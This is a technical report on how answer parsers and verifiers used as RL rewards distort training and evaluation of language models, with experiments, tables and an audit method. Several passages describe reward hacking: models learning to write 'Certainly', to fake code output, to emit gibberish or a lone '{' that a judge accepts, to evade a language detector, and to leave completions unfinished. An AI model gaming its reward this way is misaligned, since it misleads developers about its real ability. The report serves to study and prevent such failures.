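A small open testbed from June 2026 shows how differently these rewards can behave. It trained the very small model Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on 100 GSM8K problems, with eight completions per problem and a limit of 512 tokens. The prompt asked for the final answer inside answer tags. One run rewarded only the tags. Another rewarded only accuracy, using a lenient rule that could accept the reference answer even if it appeared in the middle of the working. The third combined both rewards, weighting accuracy at 0.7 and format at 0.3.

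| Reward | Responses with answer tags, before → after | Last-number accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Format only | 43.8% → 100.0% | 22.8% → 2.5% |
| Accuracy only | 39.0% → 6.2% | 25.8% → 33.5% |
| Both | 39.0% → 83.8% | 25.8% → 32.5% |

In the format-only run, 96.8% of responses had the tags after 20 steps, but accuracy had fallen to 6.0%. The model could earn the format reward by putting any number in the tags, so nothing discouraged it from dropping the steps that led to correct answers. Once nearly all completions had the tags, their rewards were equal and the updates almost stopped, so accuracy stayed low.

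In experiments by Shao and colleagues, a format-only reward raised the MATH-500 score of a much larger Qwen model, so it doesn't always have this effect. The testbed used a single random seed, and a second run could give different figures. The fall from 22.8% to 2.5% is probably too large to be chance, but the small difference in accuracy between the other two runs could easily be chance.

In the accuracy-only run, the reward didn't depend on the tags, and the model almost stopped using them. Its measured accuracy would therefore fall sharply if it were later scored with a parser that reads only the tags, even though its last-number accuracy had risen.

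#### Which extraction rule makes the best reward?

Three models were also trained in the testbed, each with a different extraction rule as the accuracy reward: the lenient rule, the last number, or a strict rule that read only the answer tags. Claude Haiku 4.5 then judged each model's answers to the same 50 test questions. The models answered these questions by always choosing the most likely next token. The last column shows their accuracy under random sampling, which they used to generate text in training.

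| Rule used as the reward | Accuracy according to the judge | Last-number accuracy with random sampling |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 46% | 26.5% |
| Lenient | 46% | 34.3% |
| Last number | 32% | 32.5% |
| Answer tags only | 48% | 28.2% |

The last-number rule had agreed best with the judge in a separate check of the extractors, but the model trained with it did worst in the judge's test. If this surprising result holds up, it would mean that the most accurate parser can make the worst reward.

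The test is too small to show this. Each question is worth 2 points, so the strict-tag model got only one more question right than the untrained model, while the last-number model got seven fewer right than the untrained model. Treating the two sets of answers as independent samples gives a 95% interval of about −5 to +33 points for that 14-point difference. Comparing the models question by question could narrow the interval, but each rule had only one training run, so the difference could still come from the random seed. The order also changes with random sampling, where the last-number model scores higher than both other models.

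In the strict-tag run, accuracy measured with the tags rose from 10.0% to 27.0%, while the share of responses with tags rose from 41.7% to 89.0%. When this gain is split into formatting and accuracy parts, as Chang and colleagues do, about 13 of the 17 points come from more frequent use of the tags and 4 from better answers. A developer who watched only the reward would greatly overestimate how much the model's arithmetic had improved.

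### Completions that reach the length limit

Training runs also limit the length of each completion, and the developer has to decide how to handle completions that reach the limit. The usual choices are to give a zero or negative reward, apply a penalty that grows with length, or mask the completion, which leaves it out of the update.

*DAPO* argues against automatically penalising cut-off completions, because sound reasoning could lose reward just for being long, which might confuse the model about whether the reasoning was valid. The first alternative it reports, masking these completions, raised the AIME 2024 score of a Qwen2.5-32B model from 30% to 36%.

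They then added a graded penalty. For a completion of L tokens, it is

- 0 if L is at most 16,384
- (16,384 − L) / 4,096 if L is between 16,384 and 20,480
- −1 if L is above 20,480

DAPO adds this penalty to an accuracy reward of +1 or −1, so a correct completion of 18,432 tokens earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The penalty discourages long completions before they reach the limit, but it also reduces the reward for some completions that finished with a correct answer. Adding the penalty after one other change raised the score from 38% to 41%. The researchers added their techniques one after another, so these gains might differ if the order changed.

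#### When masking helps

Later experiments suggest that masking helps mainly when the limit is short. The *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) project at NVIDIA trained a 7-billion-parameter model in stages with rising limits and compared masking with a negative reward at each stage:

| Limit | Result of masking |
|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | clearly better |
| 16,000 tokens | slightly better |
| 24,000 tokens | about the same |
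| 32,000 tokens | worse |

At the start of the first stage, about 30% of completions exceeded the limit, so penalising them would have punished a lot of useful reasoning. By the last stage, the penalty helped by teaching the model to be concise. The model trained with the penalty scored 71.4% on AIME 2024 and 48.0% on a set of recent programming problems, compared with 70.2% and 45.1% for the model trained with masking. The AIME gap could be chance, since the researchers put the standard deviation of such a score at 0.7 points. The programming gap is larger, and it remained when both models could write up to 64,000 tokens.

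Other teams have reached different conclusions. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* reports that Skywork-OR1's developers saw no clear benefit from masking, even with a limit of 8,000 tokens, and that DeepCoder's developers concluded that masking helps a model use longer limits after training.

The experiments in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* may explain the pattern. With Qwen3-8B models, masking helped substantially at 8,000 tokens and much less at 20,000. More of the completions that reached the shorter limit were just unfinished. Many of those that reached the longer limit were repeating themselves or failing to stop, so there wasn't as much good reasoning for masking to protect.

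This suggests treating the two kinds differently. *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026), a study of coding models, masked a cut-off completion only if it met several conditions, including that it didn't repeat itself. Training was more stable and final performance was higher than when it masked none of the cut-off completions or all of them. Masking all of them made the score rise quickly and then fall, and the outputs grew towards the length limit.

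Masking also wastes most of the batch if most completions reach the limit. A longer limit reduces this waste, and *DeepSeek-R1* reports that R1-Zero's accuracy and response length both jumped when DeepSeek doubled the limit to 65,536 tokens during training.

#### How masking can teach a model not to finish

A masked completion carries no penalty, which can remove the model's incentive to finish. Zhou, Mang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *EasyPPO*, using an older training method called PPO. PPO compares each reward with the prediction of a second network, called the critic, rather than with the group's average as GRPO does.

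In one experiment, Qwen3.5-9B was trained on programming problems with a limit of 32,768 tokens. When cut-off completions were masked for both the model and the critic, the average reward of finished completions rose, but the share of cut-off completions approached 100% and the overall reward stayed low.

The reason is that the critic had learned to predict the reward of finished completions only. If cut-off completions earn nothing, the overall reward is

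average reward = share finished × average reward of finished completions

and this kind of masking improves only the second factor. A model that finishes 90% of its completions and gets 60% of those right has an overall accuracy of 54%. One that finishes 10% and gets 80% of those right has an overall accuracy of 8%, but the masked objective prefers it. The same thing happens to a benchmark score that excludes unfinished completions, except that training can now push the model towards leaving more of them unfinished.

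Zhou and colleagues reduced the problem by masking cut-off completions for the model but not for the critic. This gave a higher reward and fewer cut-off completions, although the reward still dropped suddenly once. Without masking, the reward collapsed repeatedly.

GRPO has no critic, but its group average has a similar role. Suppose three of eight completions are correct, three are wrong and two reach the limit. The developer can mask the last two either after or before calculating the average:

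| Treatment of the two cut-off completions | Correct | Wrong | Cut off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero reward | +1.29 | −0.77 | −0.77 |
| Masked after calculating the average | +1.29 | −0.77 | no update |
| Masked before calculating the average | +1.00 | −1.00 | no update |

In the second row, the six finished completions have an average advantage of +0.26, so the update still encourages the model to finish. In the last row their average is zero, so the update no longer does this. By the reasoning in EasyPPO, masking before the average should make growing truncation more likely, though Zhou and colleagues tested this only for PPO. The word "masking" in a training report doesn't show whether the code masks before or after the average.

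How a developer treats cut-off completions should depend on the finish reason, not on whether the parser found an answer. With a permissive parser, an unfinished completion that ends "so x = 17, but wait" would earn the full reward if the reference answer is 17, and training would make such endings more likely. The share of cut-off completions is also worth plotting throughout the run. Zeng and colleagues plotted it and found that it stayed below 5% for most of their models but was high for Mistral-7B, whose long responses were gibberish in several languages.

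### Whether the reward can see the reasoning

Splitting a completion also determines which part of it the reward can influence directly. If the reward function receives only the answer segment, it can favour one style of reasoning over another only through the answers that the reasoning leads to. If it receives the whole completion, training can change the reasoning to suit the reward, which makes the reasoning less trustworthy as evidence of how the model reached its answer or whether it was misbehaving.

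Developers sometimes deliberately include the reasoning in the text they score. In the later stages of training described in *DeepSeek-R1*, a reward model for helpfulness scored only the final summary, which limited its influence on the reasoning. Another, for harmlessness, also scored the reasoning, to catch harmful content there. A third reward, based on the share of words in the reasoning that were in the intended language, made the reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered the model's performance.

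A splitting error can expose the reasoning to the grader. A parser passes on the whole completion if it doesn't recognise the model's tags, or if it is permissive and the completion is unfinished. A rule that extracts only the last boxed answer is unaffected by the wording of the reasoning, but it may reward a model that boxes its answer in the reasoning and never gives it to the user. Anything in the text, including a confident tone, can influence a judge model.

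Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) reports that a technical error gave reward code access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, and that the company doesn't know whether this significantly affected how the model reasons.

Developers can check whether reasoning text reaches a reward function by saving the exact text the function receives and searching it for reasoning tags. This search misses unfinished completions that contain no tags, but comparing the length of the saved text with the length of the answer segment would catch many of them.

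## Predicting what parser errors do to a training run

Two parsers can each reject 10% of correct answers and have very different effects on training. Suppose one runs on an overloaded server and loses answers at random, while the other rejects any answer with a full stop inside the box. Training can't teach the model to avoid the random losses, but it can teach the model to leave out the full stop. If a parser instead accepts wrong answers, the model may learn to write whatever the parser accepts.

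*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero et al., 2026) calls an error random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is correct, and systematic if it also depends on the question or on the text of the completion, such as its layout. The share of correct answers that the verifier rejects (f₋) and the share of wrong answers that it accepts (f₊) stay the same throughout training if errors are random, but can change as the model's writing changes if errors are systematic. A parser normally gives the same text the same verdict every time, so nearly all its errors are systematic.

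### How random errors weaken the learning signal

With a perfect parser, a correct completion earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. With random errors, a correct completion earns 1 − f₋ on average and a wrong one earns f₊, so the difference between them shrinks from 1 to

J = 1 − f₋ − f₊

Scoring errors shrink the gap between two models on a benchmark by this same factor. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from every completion's reward, which leaves the difference between correct and wrong completions unchanged. If the model answers a question correctly with probability A, the average reward is f₊ + A·J. A correct completion then lies (1 − A)·J above the average and a wrong one A·J below it. Both distances are J times what a perfect parser would give. With f₋ = 0.20 and f₊ = 0.10, the update favours correct answers 70% as strongly as it would with a perfect parser.

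GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ = √(q(1 − q)), where q is the average reward, so the difference becomes J/σ. Parser errors change σ too. The table shows how much of the error-free difference remains in large groups when J is 0.8.

| True accuracy on the question | Parser rejects 20% of correct answers | Parser accepts 20% of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88% | 53% |
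| 50% | 82% | 82% |
| 90% | 53% | 88% |

Accepting wrong answers therefore costs most while the model is weak, and rejecting correct ones costs most once it is strong.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, extend the argument to a whole training run. In their analysis, accuracy rises if J is positive, stays level if J is zero and falls if J is negative. As long as J is positive, errors slow the model's training but don't change its final accuracy. At J = 0.5, training needs roughly twice as many steps as it would without errors.

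To test this, they trained Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems and randomly flipped the unit test verdicts. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the validation problems. Each result below is an average of five runs.

| J | Wrong programs accepted (f₊) | Correct programs rejected (f₋) | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
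| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The sign of J predicted the direction of learning. The claim about the endpoint is untested, because training stopped after 1,410 steps, while the noisy runs were still behind. For a developer with a fixed budget, slower learning means lower final accuracy.

The two runs at J = 0.3 differ even though the factor is the same. Rad and colleagues connect this gap to their formulas for late training, but those formulas predict a better result for the run that accepted wrong programs, and that run did worse. The division by σ explains the gap better. On a question the model solves 12.8% of the time, rejecting 70% of correct programs leaves 52% of the error-free difference, while accepting 70% of wrong programs leaves 23%.

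The derivation depends on these assumptions:

- Errors depend only on whether the answer is correct.
- The model sometimes answers the question correctly, since otherwise there is nothing to reinforce.
- Updates are small enough for GRPO's clipping to have little effect. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, show that clipping limits such scaling arguments.
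- No KL penalty holds the model near its starting point. With such a penalty, the final accuracy itself depends on J, so longer training can't recover the whole loss.

Most parser errors violate the first assumption.

### Controlled errors on arithmetic problems

Egashira and colleagues put known errors into an otherwise perfect verifier. The task was to add and subtract decimals, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, and to put the answer in a box. They trained two base models for 500 steps, with four completions per question and new questions at every step. Because they also had the perfect verifier, they could follow true accuracy alongside the faulty reward. These are the accuracies in per cent on 500 new questions:

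| Error in the reward | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| No error | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts 20% of wrong answers at random | 84.0 | 89.7 |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects 20% of correct answers at random | 85.3 | 89.2 |
| Rejects 50% of correct answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects correct answers if the text contains `\[` | 85.2 | 93.0 |
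| Rejects correct answers if the text lacks `\[` | 85.1 | 84.6 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the reference | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any text containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any text containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

The sequence `\[` opens a displayed formula in LaTeX, and both models often wrote it. Rejecting answers that contained it lowered the final score by at most half a point, because the models learned to stop writing it. As with the unclosed tags in the earlier GRPO example, a correct completion that contains `\[` gets the same negative advantage as a wrong one, so the update discourages the token. Once the models stop writing it, the parser no longer makes this error and the reward is accurate.

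This works only if the model sometimes gives a correct answer in a form the verifier accepts. It can work even when such answers are rare. In another experiment, the verifier rejected every answer in English, so f₋ began near 1. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to repeat English words in a way that made the language detector misidentify the language. Both then improved at arithmetic, though later than usual.

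Training tends to make false positives more frequent because it rewards them. Suppose two of eight completions are correct and a third is wrong but is marked correct because it contains "Certainly". All three earn 1 and have the same advantage, +1.29, so the update reinforces the word as much as the correct arithmetic. Once every completion contains the word, all the rewards are equal and learning stops. The model opened with "Certainly!" and then did the sum as before, so its accuracy levelled off.

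Rewarding the word "python" was worse because completions with that word used a different method. Instead of working through the arithmetic step by step, the model wrote code that it couldn't run and made up the output. Training made this method replace the arithmetic, and accuracy collapsed even though few completions had contained the word at the start.

To predict which triggers do this, Egashira and colleagues measured two things before training: how often a phrase occurs, and its conditional advantage. The latter is the average advantage, under the perfect verifier, of the completions that contain the phrase. It is negative if those completions are less accurate than the others. The researchers then trained one model for each of 51 three-word phrases, rewarding any completion that contained the phrase. Four of them show the pattern:

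| Rewarded phrase | Frequency before training | Conditional advantage | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| reason step by | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| to the result | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| add the first | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| let me verify | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

Training collapses when a common phrase occurs with wrong answers and plateaus when it occurs with correct ones. A rare phrase that occurs with wrong answers disappears before the model can exploit it.

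The tolerance result applies directly to mathematics verifiers. With a 10% tolerance, f₊ rose to nearly 1 within about 50 steps, because an approximate answer earned the same reward as an exact one. Accepting answers on only one side of the reference halved the accepted range but did more damage, probably because it taught the model to overestimate or underestimate. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which could already get close to the right answer, collapsed at every tolerance tested except 0.0001, where it levelled off. The cascade in Xin's audit uses the same relative tolerance of 0.0001.

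The experiments also show that random errors can do substantial harm. Rejecting half of the correct answers at random lowered OLMo's score by 13.5 points in 500 steps, far more than rejecting the correct answers that contained `\[`. Egashira and colleagues describe runs with random errors as delayed but similar in final performance, which fits Qwen's results better than OLMo's.

### Rejected answers in real training runs

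*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports the audit mentioned earlier, which found that 38.5% of 226,000 rejected answers were correct. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 answered each of more than 250,000 mathematics problems four times. Two language models agreed that the rule-based checker, Prime Verifier, had wrongly rejected 87,000 boxed answers. People checked 200 of these and found one mistake.

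The 87,000 responses are about 9% of all responses and roughly 10% of the correct ones, so f₋ is near 0.10. The paper's abstract mistakenly presents the 38.5% as a share of all responses.

The problem was larger in training, where Xu and colleagues used 5,000 hard problems. On average, about 20% of all completions were correct but rejected by the checker. Early in training, the checker found no correct completion for 50% of the problems, while the language-model judges found none for only 35%. In the 15% of problems that make up the difference, the model being trained had produced at least one correct completion, but every completion earned a reward of 0, so the group gave GRPO no training signal.

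These errors cluster by question, which the J formula doesn't account for. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between checker failures on completions of the same question, though shared difficulty may explain part of it. An average J of 0.85 could mean a perfect signal on 85% of the questions and no signal on the rest, where more training steps wouldn't help.

The errors also persisted throughout training, unlike the one triggered by `\[`. The most common cause was natural language in the answer. For example, the checker rejected "odd" when the reference answer was "Any odd number of participants". A model never sees the reference, so it can't easily learn to match the wording the way it can learn to avoid a token that always fails.

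TinyV is a 1.5-billion-parameter model that rechecks the answers Prime Verifier rejects, which adds about 6% to training time. With TinyV, average accuracy on four benchmarks rose from 51.8% to 54.5% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 57.2% to 60.0% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Nearly all of Qwen2.5-7B's gain came from one benchmark, 250 questions that the researchers chose because their answers are hard to check. On the other three, the average gain was 0.2 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 1.6 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Prime Verifier scored those three, so the results may leave out improvements on correct answers that it wrongly rejects.

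Huang and colleagues measured how much the loss depends on the checker and the questions. The table gives recall (1 − f₋), the percentage of R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's correct answers that each checker accepted.

| Rule-based verifier | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | General science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERL | 92 | 86 | 89 | 78 | 35 |
| Qwen-Math | 95 | 94 | 94 | 86 | 58 |
| Hugging Face | 95 | 94 | 95 | 88 | 47 |

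The researchers think recall is lower for stronger models because they solve harder questions, whose answers are harder for rules to check. They compared different models rather than following one model through training. If the same happens as a model improves during a run, f₋ rises just when wrongly rejected answers start to do more harm.

### When the reward and true accuracy part

Huang and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B with rules alone and with a judge model that reconsidered the answers the rules had rejected. One judge was the publicly available general-verifier. The researchers made the other by fine-tuning a 1.5-billion-parameter model to check answers. These are the resulting accuracies in per cent, from six mathematics benchmarks for the first two rows and GPQA Diamond for the third:

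| Training data | Rules only | With general-verifier | With the fine-tuned judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | 55.0 | 57.0 | 55.6 |
| Skywork-OR1 | 58.7 | 60.6 | 55.5 |
| General science | 41.4 | 45.0 | 35.9 |

Fine-tuning had improved the second judge on fixed outputs. Among the answers the rules had rejected, its recall rose from 49% to 62% and its precision, the share of accepted answers that were correct, rose from 68% to 73%. But after about 450 steps of training on DeepScaleR, the reward jumped while accuracy according to GPT-4o did not, and that accuracy later fell steeply. The model had learned to output a lone "{" or a long stretch of gibberish, which the judge often accepted. The 55.6% comes from the run's best checkpoint, so it doesn't reflect the later drop in accuracy.

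The same judge without fine-tuning gave the best DeepScaleR result, 57.3%, although it too accepted many meaningless answers when the researchers tested it directly. They suspect that the model in training was too weak to find this fault. A stronger model might have found it, so one successful run doesn't show that a judge is safe. xVerify-3B, which gives its verdict without writing out its reasoning, held up in both the direct tests and a training run, where its reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's.

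### Why some studies find noise harmless and others destructive

Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on short Python tasks and flipped rewards at random, a whole group at a time. Late in training, the validation reward was within 1 percentage point of the clean run's at noise rates up to 20%, and within about 2 points at 30%, though the confidence intervals allow larger losses. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones. This lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong and by 9.8 points when all were wrong.

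Gupta and Joshi reconcile these findings by distinguishing two kinds of error. Random flips don't push training in a consistent direction, whereas the wrong references were answers that Qwen2.5-Math-7B itself had given. On a question with such a reference, the verifier rejects every correct answer and rewards the model's own mistake, so f₋ = 1 and J = −f₊, which is negative.

When every reference was wrong, the model still finished above its starting accuracy, at or slightly below the level of a model rewarded only for boxing its answer. J alone would predict collapse in this case, but format learning may have outweighed the bad signal.

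Zhu and Kang took their wrong answers from the incorrect-label experiment by Shao and colleagues, but had to clean them before use because at least 16% were correct. Some of these had been labeled incorrect because an equivalence check failed. Verification errors had made training on wrong labels look less harmful than it was.

The effect of flipped rewards also depends on how they are distributed within a group. Gupta and Joshi report that flipping 10% of individual rewards in the same Python experiments lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points. If all the completions in a group deserve the same reward, flipping all of the rewards leaves them equal and has no effect, but flipping only one gives that completion a large advantage in the wrong direction.

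Some of the apparent tolerance to reward errors may also come from the model learning the answer format. The survey cites an experiment by Lv and colleagues in which Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500 when the rewards for 40% of questions were flipped, and to 75.9% when none were. But Huang and colleagues measured 64.6% for that model before training, so the 4.8% probably reflects a poor prompt or answers the parser could not read. From a baseline of 64.6%, training without flips gained about 11 points, and flipping rewards reduced that gain by about a third.

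The survey concludes that the structure of an error matters more than its rate. Several results that it lists don't fit a simple version of this rule:

| Error | What its structure suggests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random flips on 30% of questions, Llama-3.1-8B | slower learning | collapse |
| Random flips with a KL penalty and no clipping | slower learning | losses of 0.2 to 30.7 points |
| Incomplete unit tests that accept wrong programs | plateau or collapse | higher training reward, held-out accuracy unaffected |
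| "python" trigger that works half the time | collapse | only a slight delay |

The first two rows show that the model and the training method can make a supposedly mild error severe. In a short test of the second set-up, restoring clipping recovered about 6 points. The last row has the same structure as the run that collapsed and differs only in the rate.

Gupta and Joshi account for the unit tests by separating false positives that a model can exploit from those it can't. I think this distinction is right, but it risks being circular if training collapse is the only evidence that an error was exploitable. A developer can avoid this problem by measuring the errors' frequency and conditional advantage before training. So far, the evidence that these two measures predict the outcome comes from one arithmetic task.

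Structure is therefore most useful for identifying errors that could grow during training, but it is poor at predicting how many points a run will lose. The evidence also comes mostly from one model family, since 44 of the 46 training studies in the survey use a Qwen model.

### What this predicts for common parser rules

The same questions apply to a parser. Does it wrongly reject an answer or wrongly accept one, and can the model change how often this happens? In the table, "measured" means that someone trained a model with the listed rule or a close equivalent.

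| Parser error | Kind | Likely effect on training | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects a correct answer because a required tag is missing | systematic false negative | delay while the model learns the tag | measured on similar rules |
| Rejects everything because the server has removed the tag | false negative on every correct answer | no learning | inferred from the GRPO formula |
| Last-number rule picks up a later number | systematic false negative | delay while the model learns to end with its answer | inferred |
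| Last number in a wrong solution matches by chance | nearly random false positive | slightly slower learning | inferred |
| Search-anywhere rule finds the reference in the working | systematic false positive | plateau or collapse if the model learns to list candidates | inferred |
| Completion earns 0 because it reached the length limit | systematic false negative if the reasoning was sound | shorter completions, sometimes lower accuracy | partly measured |
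| Permissive parser credits an unfinished completion | systematic false positive | more unfinished completions | inferred |

Rejecting answers with a missing tag most resembles the rule that rejected answers without `\[`. Qwen recovered almost fully from that rule, but OLMo finished 8.9 points below its clean run, so a delay can still hurt the final result. In the small testbed, the model also learned to use answer tags when the reward depended only on what was inside them. This prediction assumes that a missing tag earns a reward of 0. An extra penalty can do more harm, as it did in the experiments by Zeng and colleagues, where Llama-3.1-8B collapsed.

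A parser that takes the last number in a response will sometimes match the reference answer by chance. These matches are hard for a model to exploit when answers vary widely, because it would have to predict each reference to end on it. They are easier to exploit if many references are the same small number, since the model could then earn a steady reward by always ending with 0 or 1.

The search-anywhere rule has no such protection. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a completion that listed them all would always earn the reward. The model could learn this gradually, because naming two candidates earns the reward more often than naming one. Cheng and colleagues collected traces with conflicting answers, which show that some models already have the beginnings of this habit. Accuracy rose under the similar lenient rule in the small testbed, but a short run with a very small model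 is weak evidence about what a stronger model would learn.

With a length limit, the rate of false negatives depends on how much the model writes. *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026) notes that a correct solution earns full reward just below the limit and none just above it. Its remedy is to draw the limit at random. If the limit is equally likely to fall anywhere between 16,000 and 20,000 tokens, a correct completion of 18,000 tokens earns 0.5 on average, and shortening it a little raises the expected reward. With a fixed limit, the loss can also compound. Rad and colleagues suspect that their failing models wrote longer completions, so more of them reached the limit and earned 0, which lowered J further.

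A rule that credits unfinished completions should be easier to exploit than most other rules about length. When Egashira and colleagues rewarded any completion whose length fell within a narrow range, most models had trouble hitting that range, and training was only delayed. Reaching a length limit is easier because the model only has to keep writing. The completion must still end with the right number, so this error is most dangerous on easy questions, where the model finds the answer early and can repeat it until it reaches the limit.

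## Auditing a parser and reporting its errors

An evaluator who has saved a model's completions can measure the parser's errors without running the model again. A full audit has five steps:

1. Run the benchmark's reference answers through the parser.
2. Run a test completion for every tag and truncation case.
3. Run at least two parsers on the same saved outputs and read the disagreements.
4. Label a random sample by hand, including outputs on which the parsers agree.
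5. Compute the error rates for each model separately.

### Testing the parser on known answers

A script first puts each reference answer into a short completion, such as "The answer is `\boxed{1250}`.", and scores it against the same reference. Every completion should score 1. The script can then score each completion against the next question's reference, and nearly all should score 0. Xin's rewrites extend the test to other ways of writing an answer.

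Test completions check how the code splits the text. They should pass through the server's reasoning parser as well as the evaluation code, and the evaluator should write down the expected results first. In these examples the reference is 17 and only the answer segment counts:

| Test completion | Finish reason | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| OPEN work CLOSE `\boxed{17}` | stop | 17, correct |
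| work CLOSE `\boxed{17}` | stop | 17, correct |
| `\boxed{17}` | stop | 17, correct |
| OPEN perhaps `\boxed{17}` CLOSE `\boxed{19}` | stop | 19, wrong |
| OPEN so x = 17, but wait | length | no answer, truncated |
| so x = 17, but wait | length | no answer, truncated |
| OPEN work CLOSE So the answer is 1 | length | no answer, truncated |
| OPEN work `\boxed{17}` CLOSE | stop | no answer, finished |

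An auditor could read the completions ending in "but wait" to see whether NVIDIA's reasoning interceptor is keeping unfinished reasoning. It does so unless the evaluator turns off its `include_if_not_finished` option.

A parser can pass all these tests and still fail on real outputs. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models choose correctly between acting, asking a question and proposing to relax a constraint. GPT-6-Astra correctly chose to relax a constraint in all 720 tasks that required it, but the checker rejected all 720 responses because they omitted or left empty a required field that the prompt had not consistently specified. In another test, the checker rejected 501 of 540 first responses from Gemini 3.1 Pro because the model had wrapped its data in Markdown code fences.

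When a strong model fails this often, the evaluator should suspect the prompt or the parser. The evaluator can rescore the saved outputs with a parser that strips code fences, but a clearer prompt requires new outputs and may change more than their format. In a related test, explicit format instructions raised the share of task pairs on which Astra made both decisions correctly from 76.7% to 98.3%.

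### Comparing parsers and labelling a sample

Rescoring responses with a second parser can show that a published effect depends on the parser used. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) studied whether a model's earlier yes-or-no verdicts in a conversation influence its next one. The original parser detected "no" more readily than "yes". Rescoring 75,898 responses with a parser that treated both alike raised the measured effect from 0.14 to 0.17 standard deviations.

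The second parser shouldn't have access to the reference answer, because it might then find that answer somewhere in almost any long response. *What Changes When Fact-Verification Scores Improve?* (2026) follows this rule. Its alternative parser accepts clear variants of the requested format but rejects responses that hedge or name conflicting labels.

Reading only the outputs on which two parsers disagree misses the errors that both make. Medical researchers have the same problem when they compare two imperfect tests and use a third only where the results conflict. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review, reports that experts typically advise against this method because it gives biased estimates.

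Suppose two parsers disagree on 60 of 1,000 completions. The evaluator labels all 60 and a random 100 of the other 940, and finds that both parsers were wrong on 3 of those 100. At that rate, both parsers would be wrong on about 28 of the 940, and labeling only the disagreements would miss all of these errors.

The labels should also separate parser errors from model errors. In *KMMMU*, three annotators marked whether the parsed answer matched the one in the response, or whether the response had no complete answer. They then judged correctness twice, once from the full response and once from the parsed answer. If the response is right but the parsed answer is wrong, the parser caused the error. The annotators could see the reference answer, which might lead them to read an ambiguous response as correct. Hiding the reference answer until they have written down the model's answer avoids this.

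Pooling results across models can hide which model is failing. In the fact-verification study, when the models had to answer in codes, Llama's responses on one dataset were invalid in 14.0% of observations and Qwen's in 0.1%, but the pooled rate was 7%.

### An audit of 500 completions

The small testbed from June 2026 includes an audit of three extraction rules. Its author generated 500 completions and had Claude Haiku 4.5, the testbed's judge, identify the final answer in each. The table compares the rules' verdicts with verdicts based on the judge's answers.

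| Rule | Correct, credited | Wrong, credited | Correct, missed | Wrong, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match anywhere (lenient) | 135 | 57 | 5 | 303 |
| Last number | 128 | 5 | 12 | 355 |
| Answer tags only (strict) | 44 | 2 | 96 | 358 |

In every row, the credited and missed correct answers add up to 140 out of 500 completions, so the model's accuracy according to the judge was 28.0%. Each rule's score is the number of completions it credited divided by 500. Precision is again the share of credited completions that were correct, and recall is 1 − f₋.

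| Rule | Score | Precision | Recall | f₋ | f₊ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match anywhere | 38.4% | 70.3% | 96.4% | 3.6% | 15.8% |
| Last number | 26.6% | 96.2% | 91.4% | 8.6% | 1.4% |
| Answer tags only | 9.2% | 95.7% | 31.4% | 68.6% | 0.6% |

A rule can have high precision and still mismeasure accuracy. The strict rule was almost always right when it credited an answer, but it missed more than two-thirds of the correct ones. The last-number rule came within 1.4 points of the judge's figure, partly because the wrong answers it credited offset the correct ones it missed, and partly because the model was weak. At the same error rates, the rule would give a model with a true accuracy of 90% a score of only 82.4%.

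All these figures depend on the judge. To check it, the author labelled the final answer in 50 completions by hand, and 48 of the labels matched the judge's. The author attributed both mismatches to mistakes in the hand labels, such as typing 3546 instead of 3456.

Fifty completions is a small sample, even if the judge made no errors in it. When a sample of n labels contains no errors, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about 3/n, which is 6% here. The judge could therefore have misread up to 30 of the 500 completions, more than the 17 on which it disagreed with the last-number rule. That rule's true error rate is uncertain, although its lead over the other two is probably too large for judge errors to explain. Lowering the limit to 1% would take 300 labels without an error. The author also settled the disagreements after reading the judge's explanations, which may have favoured the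 judge. The check would have been stronger if a second person had settled them without seeing the explanations.

### Correcting a score

Solving the earlier formula for measured accuracy, m, gives the true accuracy A:

A = (m − f₊) / (1 − f₊ − f₋)

In the example from the start of the report, m = 0.724, f₊ = 0.02 and f₋ = 0.10. The formula gives 0.704 / 0.88 = 0.80, the model's true accuracy.

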